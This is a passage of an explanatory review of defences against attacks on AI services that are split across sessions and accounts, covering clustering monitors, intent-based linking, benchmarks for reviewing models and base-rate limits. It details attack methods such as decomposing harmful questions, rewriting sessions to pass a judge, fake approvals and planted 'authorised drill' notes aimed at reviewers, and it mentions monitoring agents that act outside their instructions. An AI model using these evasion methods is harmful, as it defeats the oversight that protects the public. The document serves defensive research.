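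1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous without changing the topic, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. Three strong models that seldom refuse answered them. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which all three agreed.
3. They kept the 1,227 that the safety-trained Claude models refused.
4. They kept those that two weaker models got wrong in at least four runs out of five. This left 50 questions in biology, along with some in cybersecurity.

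The "correct" answer is the one the three models agreed on, so a mistake they share would count as correct. The researchers define the uplift from a guarded model on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the guarded model's help and r_weak is the share the attacker's own weak model completes alone. The weak model did about as well as guessing. In the attack, it split each question into parts, put them to the guarded model, and combined the replies. The last column gives results for an improved version, in which the researchers had trained the splitting model on harmless examples.

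| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it matched the best jailbreak, and on Gemini, which answered most questions anyway, it did worse. The test had only 50 questions, so small gaps mean little. GPT-5 refused about half of the parts in the original version of the attack, so a provider that counted refusals for each user would have had some evidence against this attacker.

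The parts were hard to recognise individually. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on them, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the attack data raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

The simplest way to use a user's history is to classify their latest prompts together, up to the hundred or so that fit in the classifier's context. An attacker defeats this by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out. Brown and colleagues instead score every prompt and keep the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A model then classifies the user based on those 30 prompts together. With Llama-3-70B as the model, AUROC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so most of the benefit depended on using a model that could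 infer how the prompts were related.

The researchers found that diluting an attack with many harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried. For example, if a user sends 400 prompts, ten of them harmful, and the scoring model wrongly gives high scores to 8% of the rest, about 31 harmless prompts and the ten harmful ones are candidates for 30 places.

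### An attack spread over many accounts

A buffer for each user doesn't help if every piece of the task comes from a new account. In 2026, Davis Brown and several of the same researchers studied this case using the test attack described in an earlier section, which a one-context monitor caught only about 20% of the time. In that attack, one model has the whole task, gives other agents narrow, disguised pieces of it without revealing the goal, and collects their results in a database.

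The planning model can be weak. On ten hard exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none alone, but it solved 37 to 40% when it supervised agents running on GPT-5.2, the guarded model. GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% alone and 90 to 100% with the same agents, so GPT-5.2 added little. Such attacks are therefore most useful to people whose own models are much weaker than the guarded ones.

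Brown and colleagues found that spreading the task out also delayed detection, so the attack could take more than twice as many actions before the monitor caught it. On average, the monitor caught split attacks within one context while they were still gaining access to the target. The distributed version could carry out essentially the whole intrusion before it was detected.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

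Their defence links requests by content as they come in, and processes each one in five steps.

1. Score. A standard monitor reads the request with its own context and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Embed. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. Assign. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of related requests from any account, and picks the nearest. If none is near enough, the request starts a new cluster.
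4. Store. It saves the text and score in the cluster's buffer and drops exact duplicates.
5. Escalate. It allows most requests without further checks. It calls a reviewing model, which reads the most suspicious material in the cluster, if the request's own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from several sessions.

The third step uses the routing formula

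j\* = argmax ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩, for j from 1 to Mₜ

Here eₜ is the embedding of the request at time t, cⱼ is the centre of cluster j, and Mₜ is the number of clusters. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. More similar texts give a larger total, and the formula picks the cluster with the largest. Suppose a request scores 0.31, 0.82 and 0.47 against three clusters, and the system requires at least 0.75 to join one. The request joins the second cluster, whose centre then shifts to account for it. If its best score had been 0.60, it would have started a fourth cluster.

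The cost of processing a request is

Tₜ = O(1) + O(dMₜ + Mₜ log Mₜ) + qₜC

The first term is the fixed amount of compute the standard monitor uses. The second covers comparing an embedding of d numbers with every cluster centre and sorting the results. C is the compute the reviewing model uses, and qₜ is 1 if the system calls that model and 0 if not. If embeddings have 1,000 numbers and a million stored transcripts form 5,000 clusters, the comparison takes about 5 million multiplications. Comparing the request with every transcript would take a billion, and regrouping all the transcripts from scratch would take on the order of a million billion.

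To decide whether a cluster needs review, the system compares the sum of the cluster's k highest scores with a threshold. It also requires k earlier entries above a minimum score. In the invented example below, k is 3, the threshold is 1.6 and the minimum score is 0.4. A single request needs a score of 0.7 to trigger review by itself. All five requests fall into the same cluster.

| Request | Account | Score | Sum of the three highest scores | Review |
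|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.45 | 0.45 | No |
| 2 | B | 0.55 | 1.00 | No |
| 3 | C, an unrelated customer | 0.10 | 1.10 | No |
| 4 | D | 0.50 | 1.50 | No |
| 5 | E | 0.60 | 1.65 | Yes |

Each request scores well below 0.7 and comes from a different account, but the fifth triggers a review. Adding up all the scores would eventually flag any busy cluster or long conversation. Limiting the sum to three entries prevents this, because a thousand harmless requests that score 0.10 each still produce a sum of only 0.3.

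### How much the clusters helped

The researchers hid attacks in recorded programming and web-browsing sessions, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini. In the table, "stateful" means the clustering system.

| Harmless traffic, compared with harmful | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
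| 10 times as much | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times as much | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times as much | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times as much | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times as much | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

To catch 85% of the attacks, the standard monitor had to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor it was compared with.

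The standard monitor does surprisingly well here for one that had caught only a fifth of such attacks. Brown and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the way they count may account for much of it. An attack consists of several conversations, and catching one is enough. The paper's example of 272 harmful conversations, divided among 50 attack tasks, gives about 5.4 for each. If a monitor had an independent 20% chance of catching each conversation, it would catch at least one with probability

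1 − 0.8^5.4 ≈ 70%

If this is the reason, each extra account gives a stateless monitor another chance to catch the attacker, and clustering still helps, but less than the 20% figure suggests.

Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Their figures show recall falling, but they don't measure the narrowing well because the results for 10 and 100 times as much harmless traffic use different false positive rates. A decline would make sense because more harmless requests would land in each cluster and could take places among the highest scores. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

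The paper also reports how many turns the attacker took before the first detection. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, this figure fell from 37.2 with the standard monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one, which matches the paper's claim of catching attacks about 30% earlier. Both figures are high percentiles, but the text calls them the 99th and a chart caption calls them the 90th, and nothing else in the paper settles which is right. In a test with 50 attack tasks, a 99th percentile would depend on the one or two slowest detections. Missed attacks also count at their full length, so part of the improvement may come from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

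For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor. The rest had to wait for the reviewing model. The system therefore concentrates its delay on a few users, some of them innocent people whose requests ended up in a suspicious cluster.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. A dashboard showed them the suspicion scores and cluster assignments for their requests, information a real attacker would not have.

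They found two main weaknesses. The first was that the embedding model could put pieces of the same task into neighbouring clusters if they used different file names or vocabulary, and none of those clusters gathered enough evidence for a prompt review. To address this, they had the system consult a set of related clusters. The second was that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious entries reduced this problem.

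Some attackers wrote fake approvals into their requests to try to mislead the reviewing model. The system caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation. These rates combine results from several versions of the monitor, so they don't measure the final version's success rate.

The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though it wasn't designed to. People looking for a working jailbreak try many variants, and these users kept reusing theirs after switching user names, so the variants ended up in the same clusters. Flagging became more common as related activity built up in other sessions, while more text from the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. An attacker who perfected a prompt elsewhere and sent it only once would leave much less related activity to cluster.

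### Linking by learned intent

General-purpose embeddings group texts mainly by subject and wording, so a change of vocabulary could separate the pieces of an attack. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train an embedding model to group requests by purpose instead. They assume the provider has no usable account, session or network data, only a mixed stream of anonymous requests from all users.

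In one example, a person wants to burn down a house for the insurance money. They ask about overloaded circuits in one request and outdated wiring in another, as a homeowner or an electrician might. The training has to link this person's requests without including similar ones from an electrician.

The researchers collected 8,681 malicious goals from safety benchmarks and had three language models split them into parts. They kept a split only if every part passed as safe and the combined answers were harmful and usable. The parts of a goal, together with the original goal, share one label. For a malicious request i, the training tries to reduce

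Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

where z is a request's embedding, P(i) is the set of other requests with the same label, p runs over that set, j runs over all other requests in the training batch, and τ controls how sharply the formula reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is large when i is closer to its partners than to everything else.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and request i has one partner. At first, its similarity to the partner is 0.2 and its similarities to two harmless requests are 0.5 and 0.1, so the loss is about 3.07. If training moves these similarities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the loss falls to about 0.001.

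Sun and colleagues call the method asymmetric contrastive learning because harmless requests appear in the denominator of the loss, so training pushes malicious requests away from them but never pulls harmless requests together. When the researchers tried a version that clustered both kinds, performance collapsed. Leaving the original goals out of the training also made results much worse. A goal can link two parts of a plan that have nothing obvious in common, because each part is related to it.

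At run time, TwinGate first uses an ordinary embedding model to check whether a new request closely matches an earlier one. If it does, the system repeats its earlier verdict, which protects common harmless questions from being blocked. If there is no match, the specially trained model looks for earlier requests with a similar purpose, and the system blocks the new request if it finds even one.

The first part of an attack always gets through, because the system blocks a request only when it matches an earlier one. In the researchers' test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically received one or two answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests instead of one lowered recall from 0.77 to 0.73, and requiring three lowered it to 0.51. But when a single match is enough, the system never checks whether the earlier request came from an attacker. If the trained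 model wrongly matches two students' questions about the same reaction, the system answers the first student and refuses the second.

On their own test set, Sun and colleagues report a recall above 0.76 with fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests blocked. A monitor that reread a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of them. The 0.2% counts single requests, so it isn't comparable with Brown and colleagues' rates, which count whole conversations. The harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and the malicious ones from safety benchmarks, so the share of harmless requests blocked could be much higher for people who work on sensitive subjects.

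An automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. TwinGate stored the failed attempts and could match later ones against them, which helped the defence. Rephrasing every request raised the success rate to 16%, and an attack that used the model's internal weights raised it to 18%. In another test, the researchers left one of the three task-splitting models out of the training data and then tested TwinGate on that model's attacks. Performance dropped only slightly, but the training data still included a closely related model from the same Qwen3 family, so the result is weak evidence of how TwinGate would handle a person who splits tasks in an unfamiliar way.

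With four processors, the system handled more than 1,700 requests a second and kept the delay under 300 milliseconds for 99% of them. Memory limits the system more than speed does. One 40-gigabyte processor could hold about 6 million past requests, or about an hour of traffic at that speed. If the system simply deleted the oldest requests, patient attackers could wait until theirs were gone, so the researchers merge similar old requests instead. Detection held up when the memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic. At full speed, storing even that share would fill about six such processors for every day of history, in each of the system's two databases.

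### Ordinary users who act alike

Any system that links people by what they write will also find innocent groups. For example, a class may ask about the same homework on the same evening, or a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measures this problem in logs of real ChatGPT conversations and concludes that a monitor can pick out a campaign only if no innocent group looks more unusual in the same week.

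Khilar, an independent researcher, studied distillation rather than split tasks. He hid 50 colluding accounts among ordinary ones, each sending no more traffic than a typical user. His monitor calculates how each account's mix of topics differs from the previous month's traffic, a difference that can be drawn as an arrow. If a colluder adds ordinary questions as cover, the arrow gets shorter but still points the same way, so the best version of the monitor compares only the arrows' directions.

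He finalized the design and then ran it once on 17 later weeks of data. It caught undisguised campaigns every week and raised false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks. When ordinary questions made up half the traffic from the colluding accounts, it still caught the campaign in 50 to 96% of weeks, depending on the setup. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost nothing.

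These tests were easier than monitoring a large service would be, because colluders made up 14 to 50% of the accounts examined at once. Among 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no version of the monitor that caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms low. The monitor also could not distinguish distillation from legitimate testing. When he simulated a customer running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, one version raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

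Real campaigns can be much easier or much harder to link. Khilar cites two from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The larger ran more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months, and Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. The other was a relay that sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six a day per account. Thousands of people wrote those requests for their own purposes, so the requests may share nothing that distinguishes them from other traffic. Identity signals would be more likely to link these accounts.

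Content and identity signals are more useful together. In Khilar's development tests, almost all the accounts that one version of the monitor flagged were colluders, but they made up only 12 to 31% of the campaign. An investigator could then look for other accounts that shared their cards, devices or addresses. Khilar also gave the monitor 30% of the colluding accounts, as if identity signals had already exposed them, and it used content to recover 96 to 100% of the whole group. For that test he also told it how many colluders there were and set its thresholds with knowledge of the test data, so a provider working on live traffic should expect to find fewer.

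## What the reviewing model should read

Linking produces a set of sessions that may belong to one task, and a reviewing model then judges whether they do. It can read each session alone, the whole log in order, a report built from summaries of the sessions, or a small store of selected fragments. A model that reads too little can't connect the steps of an attack, but one that reads everything may overlook some of them.

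### CSTM-Bench

CSTM-Bench, which Azarafrooz released in April 2026, compares three of these inputs but not summaries. It has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. A request counts as a violation only if it breaks the written policy for the agent's role. An attack scenario averages about 26 messages, nearly all in separate sessions, and about four of them carry part of the attack. Language models wrote the conversations. Azarafrooz padded short messages with code, documents or old chat history, so the relevant part may be one paragraph in a long message.

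Of the 28 harmless scenarios, 14 are ordinary work and 14 are hard cases that resemble an attack but stay within the policy. In some hard cases, a user sends a long run of routine approval requests and then asks the agent to approve one more thing. In others, parallel agents each receive half of an instruction, and the halves look coordinated only when read together.

Azarafrooz then made a second version of the attacks, aimed at a session judge, a model that reads one session at a time. The judge had flagged 113 of the 629 sessions in the attack scenarios. A stronger model rewrote the user's messages in those sessions, read the judge's objections and tried again, up to six times per session. It had to keep every web address, file path and tool name, so the evidence connecting the sessions survived. It got 90 of the 113 sessions past the judge. In 12 scenarios, no single session looked wrong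 any more. (The paper's text says 14, but its results table shows 12.)

All three setups used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewing model. The session judge raised an alarm if any one session broke the policy. The full-log reader received every message in order in a single call. The fragment reader received a filtered selection of at most 50 messages.

| Reader | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, hard cases |
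|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Fragment reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The false alarms are the same for both versions because the rewriting left harmless scenarios alone.

The session judge scored perfectly on the original version but raised false alarms in 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. Harmless scenarios average roughly 17 sessions, and a judge that wrongly flagged only 2% of sessions would raise a false alarm in about 29% of scenarios that long. The perfect score also shows that detecting the original attacks did not require linking sessions, since each attack contained at least one session that gave it away.

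The rewritten version is the better test of linking. Azarafrooz lists which attacks each reader caught, and the lists overlap only partly.

| Session judge | Full-log reader | Attacks | Of these, caught by the fragment reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Caught | 8 | 8 |
| Caught | Missed | 6 | 5 |
| Missed | Caught | 5 | 4 |
| Missed | Missed | 7 | 2 |

The full-log reader caught five attacks that the session judge missed, including one that collected passwords step by step and one in which the user kept changing identity. The pieces of these attacks recur across sessions, however politely each request is worded. The fragment reader missed the identity changes, probably because the softer wording made those messages look less unusual.

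A company that raised an alarm whenever any of the three readers objected would catch 21 of the 26 attacks, only two more than with the fragment reader alone. It would also raise false alarms in at least nine of the 14 hard cases. The five attacks that all three readers missed include one that relied on images and one in which agents coordinated without any revealing message from a user.

### Dilution

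The rewriting model targeted only the session judge, but the full-log reader also caught ten fewer attacks. According to Azarafrooz, this happened because the rewritten sessions are presented as scheduled tests or approved rehearsals, and both readers accept that description. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) also list false but harmless-sounding explanations among the main reasons monitors fail. They found that adding notes on where each command came from helped.

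The session judge caught six attacks that the full-log reader missed. In each of them, at least one session still broke the policy plainly enough for the judge to flag it, and the full-log reader had that session too, so false claims can't explain the misses. The logs also fit within the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The longest log filled 14.8% of the window and the average about 5%.

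Azarafrooz calls this problem dilution. When most of a log looks like authorised work, a model giving a single verdict on the whole log judges it "routine, with a few oddities", even though one of those oddities would have justified an alarm by itself. Other research makes this plausible. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on programming agents, cites evidence that longer input makes models less accurate even when they can retrieve everything they need from it.

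Still, length may not explain all six misses. The session judge raises alarms more readily than the full-log reader, as its false alarms show, so it would catch some extra attacks even if length made no difference. A better test of length would keep the instructions and the threshold fixed and add harmless sessions a few at a time.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes closer to that by varying the length of agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors it tested were near perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted the drop. A company therefore needs to test its reviewing model on logs as long as those it will read in use.

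### How the fragment reader selects messages

The selection works in five steps.

1. Describe normal work. A language model turns the agent's policy into example requests that comply with it, and the system computes an embedding of each.
2. Score each new message by its distance from those examples.
3. Keep the message if its score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise drop it.
4. If the store grows beyond 50 entries, merge two that are close in meaning.
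5. Sort the entries by weight, with the most unusual first, and give their original text to the reviewing model.

The score s and the weight w of a message are

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

w(x) = max(0, s(x) − τ)

where x is the message's embedding, μ is the average of the examples, Σ describes how widely they spread in each direction, and τ is the threshold. If embeddings were single numbers, s would be half the squared distance from the average in standard deviations. With τ = 2, a message one standard deviation away would score 0.5 and be dropped, while one three standard deviations away would score 4.5 and enter the store with a weight of 2.5.

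This method finds messages that are unusual for a role, which is easier when the role is narrow. The fragment reader caught the scenario in which harmless questions add up to a map of the organisation, in both versions. But Azarafrooz assigned that attack to a data-processing agent, which would rarely get such questions. They would stand out much less to the filter if they were sent to an office assistant that answers them all day, and a public chatbot has hardly any normal work to compare against. Brown and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using a monitor's suspicion score to rank the texts in a cluster, though a convincing false claim can lower that score too.

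The merging step has a weakness that the benchmark could not reveal. It merges the pair with the smallest value of

distance² / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

When two pairs of messages are equally far apart, the pair with the larger weights merges first, and the reviewing model then receives the text of only one message from that pair. A full store could therefore lose part of an attack while keeping messages with smaller weights. None of the attack scenarios had more than 40 messages, so they never reached the limit of 50 entries, and the limit can't explain the fragment reader's better recall. The improvement must come from the filter, the sorting or the fragment reader's separate prompt, but Azarafrooz doesn't establish how much each contributes.

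#### The cost of reordering

Sorting by weight makes the reviewing model more expensive to run, because prompt caching only covers the text before the first difference from the previous call. If a new message enters the store in eleventh place, the first ten entries are still cached, but all the later ones move down and the model has to process them again, even though their wording is the same.

Azarafrooz found that an average of 44% of the store, counting from the top, stayed in place from one message to the next. With a full store of 50 entries, the model would reprocess about 28 of them after each message. If 95% stayed in place, it would reprocess only two or three. Sorting the store by arrival time would avoid most of this reprocessing because new entries would go at the end, but the model would no longer read the most unusual messages first.

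This measure makes up 30% of the benchmark's combined score and distorts the comparison. The full-log reader has no store to reorder, so it gets a perfect 1.0 by default. It ends up with the higher combined score on the original version, 0.868 to 0.775, even though it catches fewer attacks and raises more false alarms. Azarafrooz says the two readers' combined scores are not comparable.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

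On the rewritten version, the fragment reader and the full-log reader gave different verdicts on eight attacks, and the fragment reader was right on seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This suggests that the fragment reader is better, but Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as directional because there are so few scenarios.

One person at a security company designed the benchmark and ran all the tests. Claude models did both the rewriting and the judging, so another company's model might be better or worse at judging the rewritten messages. The prompts were first drafts, and better instructions could narrow the gaps or change the order.

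The scores also don't show that an alarm would come in time. Azarafrooz's main measure is supposed to count attacks detected before the harmful step. But the full-log and fragment readers gave one verdict on each finished scenario, and the scoring treated every part of a recognised attack as detected. The fragment reader also received its messages in order of weight rather than time. Its scores of 25 and 19 therefore count attacks it recognised, some of which might have succeeded before a live system raised the alarm.

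### Summaries of summaries

Summaries let a reviewing model cover far more activity than it could read in full. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors agents that operate a computer. Its example is an agent that clicks a button on a website. The agent may be testing the site or may be part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one click looks the same in both cases.

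In the first stage, a model summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. At 300 tokens each, 400 summaries take 120,000 tokens, whereas the original interactions, at 50,000 tokens each, would take 20 million.

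The report also includes a level of harm and citations to representative interactions, so a person can check the originals. The model must also flag harms beyond the known ones listed in its instructions. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover.

Anthropic staff compared first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. But small losses matter more when an attack has several parts. If each of five steps has an independent 2% chance of an inadequate summary, the chance that at least one summary is inadequate is nearly 10%.

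A summary can also cover its own session adequately and still omit the detail that links it to another. In the five-step leak, "the agent condensed some deployment notes" is a fair account of the fourth session, but it leaves out that the notes came from a protected file. File names, addresses and data labels seem minor within one session, so a summariser is likely to drop them. The first stage could copy them into fixed fields, which would take little space.

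The second-stage reports are harder to check. Reviewers read each report first and looked at the underlying prompts only if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation. They found the reports highly reliable. But this procedure mainly tests reports that raise suspicion, because reviewers would not have checked the prompts of a harmful user whose report looked innocent. The method's recall is therefore unknown from the published figures.

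Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested the approach outside Anthropic in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025). Their monitors detected 77% of malicious computer tasks on average, and hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the stronger model. They still considered monitoring unreliable. Each task was a single agent run of at most 15 steps by default, so the test shows that summaries help a model follow a sequence of commands, but not whether they help it connect a user's activity over weeks. Their detection rate also covers only malicious tasks, so it can't show whether summaries caused more false alarms.

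Another option is to let the reviewing model search the full log. *SAFARI*, a system for finding out why agents fail, gives a model tools to search and read parts of a log, and a memory for notes. A reviewing model with such tools could recover a file name missing from a summary, if something in the summary prompted it to look.

### Text planted for the reviewing model

All four inputs contain text that the attacker wrote, and some of it may be addressed to the reviewing model. Joining sessions adds to the risk, because an attacker can spread an instruction over several harmless-looking sessions so that it becomes complete only when the provider combines them for review. CSTM-Bench includes cover-ups, in which the attacker opens another session after the attack to claim that the earlier ones were an authorised drill. If the reviewing model then withdraws its alarm, the benchmark counts the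 attack as missed, because nothing in the log can confirm the claim.

Azarafrooz argues that the fragment reader avoids this danger because it never receives the joined log. That is doubtful, because the filter keeps whatever is unusual for the agent's role, and a note to a reviewer is very unusual. The benchmark's results don't settle the question. On the original version, the full-log reader caught all three types of attack tagged with this danger, but the generator only sometimes inserts such notes.

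Some of the fake approvals that Brown and colleagues' testers wrote got past the reviewing model. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied the same problem in security logs, which record text that intruders choose, such as the user name in a failed login. Without defences, planted text succeeded in 38% of attempts when the model wrote summaries and 21% when it classified entries. Simple defences, including marking log text as untrusted and restricting the model to a fixed set of answers, cut the average success rate across all tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. These rates come from one small, older model and artificial logs, so they are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

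When the summaries failed, the model seldom declared the intrusion harmless. More often it left the attack out or played it down, so a check for explicit "harmless" verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures. In a two-stage system, the second model would have no sign that anything was missing. Sumers and colleagues keep their summariser's prompt secret to make attacks harder, but Pandey and Bhujang's attacker didn't know the exact prompt either.

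Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the reviewing model cite the specific log fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. For a claim such as "authorised drill", the citation should point to a record that the user can't write to, such as the company's list of approved tests. The model should also have no power to delete evidence or change permissions, so that if planted text causes a wrong verdict, the records needed to correct it still exist.

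## From a flag to a decision

When a reviewing model flags several sessions as parts of one attack, the provider has to decide how to respond. The right response depends on how likely the flag is to be correct. A monitor that catches most attacks and seldom flags harmless users may still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

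*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people (1%) also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring the base rate, which here is the share of people who have the disease.

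Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that searches computer logs for intrusions. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here P(A | I) is the recall, P(A | not I) is the false positive rate, and P(I | A) is the share of alarms that are correct. His example is a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so P(I) is 0.00002. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If recall drops to 70%, the share of correct alarms falls only from 66% to 58%. If the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000 instead, the share falls to about 2%.

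Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

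### A million conversations and 100 attacks

At one setting, Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. Suppose a provider handles a million harmless conversations and 100 attack campaigns. The second row of the table adds another reviewer, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
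|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 66 | 14,700 | 0.45% |
| After another reviewer | 59 | 147 | 29% |

Better recall would hardly help if the monitor were used alone. Even if it caught all 100 campaigns, the share of correct flags would rise only to 0.68%. At its present recall, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 15,000 harmless conversations if half its flags were to be correct.

The traffic in this example is invented, and a provider can't count the campaigns it fails to find. Brown and colleagues also count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests, while the false positive rate is per conversation, and one campaign may include several conversations. If each of the 66 campaigns produced five flags, about 2% of all flags would be right. But the researchers tested the monitor with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and this example has roughly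 1,800, so recall would probably be lower here.

The 29% is a generous estimate because it assumes the added reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. The harmless conversations that reach the reviewer already looked like attacks to the monitor. Brown and colleagues used the same model and safety instructions for every judgement, so a computer-security lesson that fooled their standard monitor might well fool their reviewing model too. Their 1.47% also counts refusals after the reviewing model has checked the flags, so that model has probably already removed the easiest false alarms. If the added reviewer kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, only about 2% of the remaining flags would be correct.

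A reviewer with different evidence is more useful than another model reading the same text. The reviewer could check whether the customer has registered a security test, or whether the flagged accounts share a payment card. Separate training may also help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its most capable released model, says the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that their errors are less likely to coincide.

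False flags can share a cause. A single university course might account for hundreds of them, and a provider that found the cause could remove them all at once. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues for analysing false positives as deeply as true ones.

The added reviewer also leaves few enough flags for people to check. At ten minutes per flag, checking the monitor's 14,766 flags would take a person about 2,460 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Checking the 206 that remain after the added review would take about 34 hours. People make mistakes too, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the ExploitGym test continue after the June alert.

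### Deciding before or after the answer

A provider can hold an answer until the review is finished, or release it and review it afterwards. Holding it delays harmless users whose conversations the monitor has flagged, while releasing it gives an attacker whatever the review would have blocked.

OpenAI does both with GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When it finds one of these subjects, it passes the material to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to decide which category of threat an answer belongs to, if any, and to block high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity as it writes. If this classifier detects a warning sign, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. The system then blocks the answer or resumes it, so if the check corrects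 a false alarm, the user sees a pause instead of a refusal.

OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment, which here means an agent doing something outside its user's instructions, such as transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor runs alongside the agent without making it wait. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can read an explanation and decide whether to resume. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also can't automatically pause some requests that developers send without a lasting conversation identifier, because it can't link them into one record.

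The choice should depend on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. In the five-step leak, the outside message does all the damage at once, so a review that finishes an hour later can only help the company respond. A romance scam may need weeks of messages, so suspending the account after two days could prevent most of the harm. Human review nearly always happens after the user has received an answer, because few users would wait ten minutes for one. Tracing a whole campaign takes longer. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002 after detecting it.

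### Choosing a response

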